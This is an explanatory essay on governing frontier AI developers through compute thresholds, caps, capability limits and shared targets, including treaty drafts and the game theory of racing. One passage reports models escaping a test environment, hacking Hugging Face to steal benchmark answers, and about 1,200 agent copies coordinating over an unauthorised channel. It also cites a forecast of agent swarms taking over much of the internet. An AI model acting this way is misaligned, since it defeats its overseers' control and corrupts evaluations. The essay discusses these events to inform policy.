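# Shared targets and compute caps as ways to govern frontier AI developers

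## The instruments and how the debate reached them

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a few: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese laboratories some way behind. Their models write software, carry out research and find flaws in computer systems, and the same abilities could help someone attack a network or make a biological weapon. Many researchers also fear that people will lose control of more capable models. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and lately the developers themselves have proposed rules for these companies. The proposals differ mostly in what they regulate. Some limit the computing power that goes into a model, some limit the model's capability, and some limit the total risk from all developers' models. Others audit the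 company's conduct without restricting its models.

### Counting computation

People in the field call computing power *compute* and count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, while FLOP/s is the number of such operations a chip performs each second. The legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

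A model's training compute is the total number of operations that went into training it, and one can estimate it on the back of an envelope. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the developer's software feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares its guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its guess, so two operations per token. Working out how to adjust it costs about four more. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

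training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six. The best-known threshold in American policy, 10^26 FLOP, is about sixteen times higher. A developer who quadrupled both the parameters and the tokens would just cross it, at 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a sixteenfold increase takes two years or a little less.

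The formula covers pre-training, the main run on bulk text. For models that use only part of the network for each token, it counts only the parameters in use. There is no settled rule for what else to include, so a compute figure in a statute means little unless the reader knows which operations count toward it. Most estimates leave out trial runs and the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a product. The European Union's AI Act counts those later rounds, as well as the computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model it already covered as a new one once somebody gave it further training with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

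Developers also use their chips to answer customers. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but all the answers from a popular model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more than its training did. To slow the development of better models without cutting off users of existing ones, a policy therefore has to separate the computing power used for that development, called research compute, from the rest.

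### Thresholds, caps, limits and tiers

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which duties begin, such as reporting a training run or testing the finished model. A compute cap, which some draft treaties would impose, is an amount that a developer may not exceed. The same number can serve as either, and people on both sides of the debate sometimes confuse the two. If a developer plans a run of twice 10^26 operations, a reporting threshold of 10^26 would let it train the model as long as it reported the run. A cap at that level would prohibit the run.

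The difference between thresholds and caps matters because compute is only a rough guide to danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and warns against treating it as an end in itself. A threshold that catches a harmless model leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing, whereas a cap that catches one prevents a useful model from being built. Caps therefore need a stronger justification than thresholds, and evidence that compute works well enough as a filter is not sufficient.

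Other proposals fix an outcome and leave the inputs to the developer. Such a limit or goal is a shared target when several developers or states adopt it together. One kind is the capability limit, which sets how capable a model may be before its developer has put stated safeguards in place. Halving the operations needed to train a given model gives a developer more room under a compute cap but not under a capability limit. The disadvantage of a capability limit is that a developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, but can learn the model's full capabilities only after the model exists, if at all.

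A capability limit applies to each developer separately, while an aggregate target applies to their combined total, which somebody must divide into shares. Suppose a rule allows each of five developers 10 units of whatever it measures. Together they may reach 50, and when a sixth company arrives, the permitted total rises to 60. If the total is instead fixed at 50, either all six companies get equal shares of 8⅓ units, or the sixth gets nothing or has to buy its share from the others. An aggregate target therefore keeps the total from rising with each new entrant, but it leads to continuing disputes over the shares. It also requires a quantity that can be meaningfully added across developers, and because capability cannot be, proposals of this kind concern total risk.

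A tiered regime, finally, increases audit and reporting duties in steps as a developer grows or as the measured risk of its models rises. The EU's AI Act works partly this way. Most of these duties let a company build what it likes if it tests, reports and admits auditors, though the top tier may give a regulator power to stop a release. Compute thresholds fit easily into these regimes because lawmakers need a way to assign developers to tiers. Proposals often combine several instruments, and a single essay by a company's chief executive may contain three.

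### From a pause letter to proposals for law

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio signed it (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*), but no pause followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still says the idea made little sense at the time. He argues that nobody could say what to do with the extra months because the models of 2023 could hardly act or deceive at all, and that studying them for misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

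Governments adopted milder measures, which attached duties to large models but did not forbid anyone to train them. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. This was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. The EU adopted its AI Act, with its own threshold, in June 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office.

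In 2026 AI developers themselves revived talk of slowing down, because AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI. The end point of that trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, in the extreme case with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the median respondent among 130 of its research staff guessed that AI had raised their own output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks that guess is somewhat high. The company concluded that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. A company that stopped alone would mainly change who was in the lead. Anthropic said a credible pause would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under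 the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It would also require agreement beforehand on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

OpenAI followed four days later. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), called for an international organisation able to coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". They also named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and said that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. OpenAI was therefore asking for a way to slow AI development while promising to speed it up. These positions are at least consistent if one believes, as both companies say they do, that no laboratory can reasonably slow down alone.

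Then, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The independent evaluation group METR later found that about 1,200 copies of the models, running as agents, had communicated over an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined in the intrusion (Exame, 2026, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*).

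One week after the disclosure, staff at the leading laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the number of signatories at 1,224, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz also reprinted a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

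These numbers are good evidence that people inside the companies expect to need a way to slow development, but weak evidence that they agree on when to use it. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed believing that survival depends on coordinating one. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, since a more explicit text would have lost signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that readers could take the wording to mean today's security breaches, when the signatories had something far worse in mind.

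By September the leaders of both companies were writing about slowing as something to do soon. Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Two days after the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer: "We can't pause." Bessent said that China would not pause and that nothing else would matter if it pulled ahead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* carried both remarks.

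Amodei's essay came later in the month and proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step was to seek agreement with authoritarian states, as far as it could be verified. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, but sees it as a warning about scale. Amodei forecasts that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that are no better aligned but more capable might be able to take over much of the internet.

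On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that President Trump called "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports. The accord relies on the industry to regulate itself.

The November proposals were more specific about instruments. On November 22, Pachocki suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a first capability limit, measured partly by how well a model predicts text, and keep to it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended this idea to a series of limits that could rise as safety techniques improve. They mention in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company paused training and evaluation of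 its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know what standards other laboratories were keeping.

Amodei published a second essay on the same day, about legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei asks for mandatory testing, embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei considered compute caps but preferred that an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Anthropic meanwhile delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

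### Where the positions part

The remaining disagreement is about what a rule should measure, how to check it, and whom it would bind. The two companies now nearly agree on measurement. Both want capability thresholds, though neither has named a value for the first one. Supporters of compute caps would instead measure compute, which can be counted before a model exists.

Checking compliance is harder. Anthropic concedes in its June paper that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheats during a pause could take the lead. Amodei would rely on embedded evaluators and on testers employed or licensed by government. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify the limits they propose or what would happen to a company that broke them.

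An agreement among laboratories like the one OpenAI proposes would bind only those that join, and only for as long as they choose to stay. Amodei's law would bind every frontier company within American jurisdiction and exempt smaller ones. Neither would by itself bind a developer in China, which was Bessent's objection in September.

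## The case for capping compute

A government that wants to limit AI development has to limit something it can find, count and withhold. A frontier model requires compute, data, algorithms and people who know how to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues compared these four inputs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and judged compute the easiest to govern. The nineteen authors, five of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which policies should follow and did not recommend a cap, but advocates of caps rely on the same reasoning.

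### What makes compute governable

Large-scale AI development is hard to hide. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centers that can cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a yardstick in the field, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Its owner needs building permits and a large allocation of power, which are harder to conceal than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick.

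Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is easy to measure, too. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts come closest, but they favour older researchers and vary from field to field.

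Finally, very few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging technique that frontier AI chips require. Three firms produce the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines used for the finest circuits. A regulator with access to those factories could follow nearly every new AI chip from the production line to the data center.

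Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and they don't rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any of them. These ratings are their judgments, but it would be hard to argue for a different order.

Control over compute is useful only if compute strongly affects how capable a model is. Developers have paid for the steep growth in training compute since 2010 because it produced better models. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law, although scaling laws are poor at predicting when a particular ability will appear.

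Regulators also have a reason to intervene during development. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train, and thieves can copy it. Once a model is stolen, a regulator has little hope of finding every computer that runs it. Sastry and colleagues therefore think rules on deployment cannot prevent the worst harms without rules on development.

All of this shows that states could enforce a limit on compute, but not where they should set it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. A lower threshold leaves fewer dangerous models beneath it, but inspectors then have to find much smaller clusters.

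### A ceiling on each training run

The simplest cap applies to a single training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one as treaty articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an executive council, on which both countries would hold a veto. A technical body would run the system from day to day.

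The draft first defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so fine-tuning counts as well as pre-training. Chips can perform more operations per second at lower numerical precision. The draft therefore counts operations either as they are or converted to 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to lower precision.

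Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first provide the training code, supervised access to the training data, and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if the model shows worrying abilities.

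Training above 10^24 FLOP is forbidden. The technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but the council can veto them.

The draft treaty separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, to prevent substantial improvements to existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the parameters of many for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those copies, so the draft restricts their further training by counting any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

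The remaining rules concern chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would register these clusters, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

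The number 16 makes sense only alongside the limits on training. If people may keep small clusters that nobody monitors, those clusters must be too slow to train a forbidden model in any reasonable time. The check is a single division:

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them peak at 1.58 × 10^16. At 40% utilization, they perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days, and reaching 10^24 takes about five years.

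Scher and colleagues use assumptions less favorable to their own proposal. With 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak speed, and 50% utilization, they get 7.3 days and two years. Two years is still a long time to run an illegal project on hardware that is going out of date. The post-training ban gets much less protection. Under the same two sets of assumptions, a cluster that nobody has to declare would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months or about ten weeks. The draft has to rely on informants, intelligence work and the monitoring of chip sales against that kind of violation. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down, perhaps to eight H100s.

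They would also have preferred to cap capability directly, but a developer cannot measure it before training the model. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous either, so they set the limit slightly below the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example would use six times the limit. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists.

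A ceiling this low leaves some room for error, but that room shrinks as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which its authors call controversial and normally a bad idea. They accept other drawbacks too: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

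### Why proposed ceilings differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specify thresholds. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

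| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Processing speed banned above | Processing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
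| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Part of the gap comes from how the proposals treat training runs below the ban. Miotti and Aguirre would require licences from 10^25 FLOP upward, so a regulator could still refuse a run well short of 10^27. Their ban is a backstop to the licensing system, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on the ban itself.

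The rest reflects different views about how far models near today's frontier can be trusted. Scher and colleagues want to stop capability from advancing at all, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A ban at 10^27 makes sense only if one expects models somewhat larger than today's can be acceptable under supervision.

The proposed limits can be compared with thresholds in existing law. President Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, as Rahman (2026) sets out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* California's Senate Bill 53 also uses 10^26, and the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10^25. A developer planning a run slightly above 10^25 FLOP must test the model under European law, would need a licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's plan, and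 could not train it at all under Al Ramiah's.

Aguirre and Miotti both propose a ceiling of 10^27 operations for a training run, but they set different limits on processing speed. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, hardware running at full speed would reach the ceiling in 116 days. At Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, it would take more than three years, so a developer who kept to that limit would be unlikely ever to reach the ceiling.

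### Reserving compute for customers and safety

A compute cap on each training run does not limit how many runs a developer makes. The final training run uses only about a tenth of a developer's research and development compute, according to an estimate based mainly on one company in one year. The rest goes to experiments, discarded attempts and producing training data, and this work yields much of the progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself, while others would limit the compute available for it.

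The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, understands pacing as a policy that would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the policy would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers or to making the research safer.

The most specific plan of this type is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. The group had already published a plan for an international slowdown, and it wrote this domestic version within a week of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The group calls its proposals tentative.

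The plan starts with a pause. The US government would require frontier companies to use their compute only for inference, running existing models to answer outside customers' requests. Any leftover chips would stand idle. Companies would keep their revenue but could not train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap. Companies could still produce training data for use after the pause, and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

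The next stage replaces the pause with two minimum shares, or floors. Companies would have to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for building more capable models. Because serving customers can produce training material, companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. Auditors embedded in each company would check how it used its compute.

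This would be a drastic change for many companies. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The customer share, at most 27%, would have to grow to more than two and a half times its size to meet a 70% floor.

The safety floor raises the harder problem of deciding what counts as safety research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the company understands its own experiments far better than any inspector does. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and product work, so it proposes that auditors check whether the company has published the code and results rather than try to separate the two.

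A company that publishes the results of its safety allocation has less to gain from secretly using it to improve its models. It would pay for all of the compute and then give the results to its competitors, so it would do better to use the compute for real safety work. Outsiders could also notice a flagrant violation in the published work.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that researchers will not want to run a safety experiment on their company's best model if they must then publish code that reveals how the model works, and that experiments on other models may be less useful. The plan lets companies withhold such details if the exception is approved in advance or by auditors on appeal. It also starts the floor at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it on capability, and raises it to 25% only once the arrangement seems to work. The group considers another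 option competitive with this one, in which safety research would stay private and auditors would check its purpose and estimate how much it had helped the company's models.

### How much time the floors would buy

The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of the floors. It assumed that companies adopt them when they reach Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. Its team's median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. It also assumed that companies spend the free 5% of compute on capability research, and that the published safety work advances capability as much as another 5% would. Capability research would then proceed as though it had 10% of all compute.

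The project's own assessment is that the floors delay development mostly while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the delay later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the models could help with safety research, so in principle it prefers a limit on assessed risk.

A separate model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, allows a rough check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at full speed, 18 months pass between Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the model, a developer at full speed spends half its compute on capability research. Total compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

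Gan represents the floors as a rule that cuts the research share from 50% to 7.7%. That is 6.5 times less compute, so research starts out about 2.55 times slower, the square root of 6.5. The 18 months do not become 46, however, because total compute keeps growing and research compute grows with it. With compute doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve, and the new duration is

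12 × log₂[1 + 2.55 × (2^(18/12) − 1)] ≈ 30 months

The delay is therefore one year, about as long as the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped altogether. With the project's own assumption of a 10% share, the same formula gives a delay of about 28 months.

The formula also shows that most of the added time comes early. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan puts the halfway point in capability at about month 15 of the full-speed path. Under the floors, it comes at about month 26. Eleven of the twelve added months therefore fall in the first half, and the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger, gets less than one month. The AI Futures Project found the same weakness in its own model.

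The extra year's effect on safety depends on what safety researchers achieve in it. If they achieve nothing, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because the world spends longer with each risky model in use. In ten versions of the scenario where safety research does help, the floors lower the probability by 15 to 71 points. The direction of these results is more informative than their size, because the starting probability of 75% is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project and nobody has measured how much safety a month of research produces.

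A floor set as a percentage also constrains a developer less as its total compute grows. A developer whose research share falls from 50% to 5% loses nine tenths of its research compute on the first day. If its total compute doubles every six months, research is back to the original amount after about 20 months, with no breach of the rule. Buying more chips would shorten that time, so the floor gives the developer a reason to buy them. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the floors as it learned more, so the government would need to keep raising the percentages.

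### A hard cap on research compute

An absolute limit avoids that problem. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for research and development each year, with a progressive tax just below the cap. A second cap, on individual training runs, would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but wants the tools ready in case it is.

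A tax suits harm that grows gradually with the pace of AI, because it slows development while letting the most valuable research continue. A cap is more suitable where harm might arrive all at once, as with a loss of control, because nobody knows what tax rate would keep companies below the dangerous level. Calero thinks tradable permits, like those used for carbon emissions, are less suitable. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a computing operation used in frontier research is not equivalent to one used by a startup.

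Calero argues for limiting research compute partly because the alternatives have flaws. A flat tax on tokens would fall on the use of AI, whereas the worst risks come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It would discourage running an old, harmless model as much as running a new, dangerous one. To address unemployment, Calero does favour a tax on use, but one that rises with the model's capability.

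A moratorium on new data centers is also too broad. It would slow the everyday use of AI as much as the training of new models, and it would hold back specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. Society would lose the chance to get used to AI while it is still relatively weak.

Calero objects that a six-month pause on training could come too early. In Calero's view, safety work is most productive shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can study systems that nearly have it. A pause that ends earlier only delays this stage. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so developers move faster than before once it ends. This stored-up potential, called an overhang, could shorten the stage when safety work is most productive. Calero would instead slow development throughout that stage with a compute cap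 that rises gradually.

Gan's model complicates the objection. If safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers afterwards pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability. Calero assumes that people use the time near the dangerous levels well, so that more time there is better. If they do not, more time there only increases exposure to the risk. But Gan's result assumes that the risk of each advance does not depend on how fast it happens, which might well be false during a rapid catch-up.

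Calero admits that a cap on research compute is harder to enforce than a cap on a training run. Research consists of thousands of small jobs, and a company might evade the cap by labelling some of them as serving customers or by dividing itself into several firms. An auditor could subtract the compute used for customers from the company's total and compare the remainder with what the company reports. A very large training run would be harder to disguise, which is another reason for the cap on training runs. Calero leaves open where to set any of these limits.

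Another, more basic doubt is how much a cap on research compute would slow research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that it would slow research a great deal. They study the length of tasks that AI systems can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In their model, investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, so growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's own projection of slower compute growth, they find that systems able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

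Their model assumes there will be no takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without needing more chips. Such a takeoff is one of the main dangers Calero's cap is meant to contain, so their result is little evidence of how well the cap would work there. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reaches the less encouraging conclusion that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even doubling a cap would make relatively little difference to how many innovations it blocked. Caps might have a noticeable effect if set 10 to 100 times below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025, which is much closer to the ceiling in the draft treaty than to the limits of Miotti and Aguirre.

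## The case for shared limits on capability

One reason to limit capability rather than compute is that better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same compute cap. However, a company that accepts a capability limit when its rivals do not may fall behind them.

### Why developers race when they would rather not

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI labs. In an example with two developers, A and B, each can either be cautious, which means holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, or race. The scores below rank the four possible results for each company, counting money and safety together.

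| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B is cautious, company A gets 3 points from caution and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from caution and 2 from racing. Racing is one point better for A either way, and the same holds for B. Both companies therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. Exchanging promises does not help, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

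Now suppose both accept a common limit. Inspectors catch a breach with probability p, and whoever they catch pays a penalty worth F points. Racing gains one point but costs p × F on average, so caution is the better choice whenever

p × F > 1

A limit that is hard to check needs an implausibly harsh penalty. A penalty of 2 points deters breaches only if inspectors catch more than half of them. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 points, far more than either company can win by racing.

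Companies that face the same choice every month can also punish each other for racing. Suppose each stays cautious until it discovers the other racing, then races permanently. A company that cheats gets 4 points a month instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 2 a month afterwards. If each company values next month's points at 90% of this month's, cheating earns more overall only if it stays hidden for at least seven months. The AI Futures Project expects that companies could do something similar once they trust the same outside risk assessments, slowing down in small steps while watching each other. It also calls the arrangement very fragile, since one company that broke away could send all of them back to racing.

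The scores are invented, and real companies may rank the results differently. A company that thinks a race could end in catastrophe for everyone might value racing against a cautious rival at 2.5 instead of 4. It would then prefer caution if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be cautious too. Such a company needs reassurance about its rivals more than it needs penalties. OpenAI expressed this need for reassurance when it complained that it did not know its rivals' standards.

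Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way the scores could change. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the table, a recruiting advantage would raise the score for caution. If it raised that score by more than one point, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and nobody would need an agreement. Amodei calls these effects very strong but still asks for legislation, so presumably he does not think they are enough at this stage.

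### What caution has cost

Both companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026 without any agreement. OpenAI's September pause followed a security incident and ended on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Altman and Brockman did not say how much it cost the company.

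In August, OpenAI was more specific about how safety measures affected its work. By then, tighter security in its research systems had caused significant expense and delay, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival that did no monitoring could therefore run six agents on the chips OpenAI needs to run five.

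Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. No safety incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and the company will wait longer if its security is still unsatisfactory in January. The delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Its smaller research projects continued.

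Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. New models also went on sale in September and November. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors.

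Companies can pause for a few weeks despite competition, but nobody has tested whether one could stop alone for six months. The case for a shared limit depends on these longer delays. In September, Altman talked with OpenAI's staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Each company instead paused on its own.

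### A limit on prediction error

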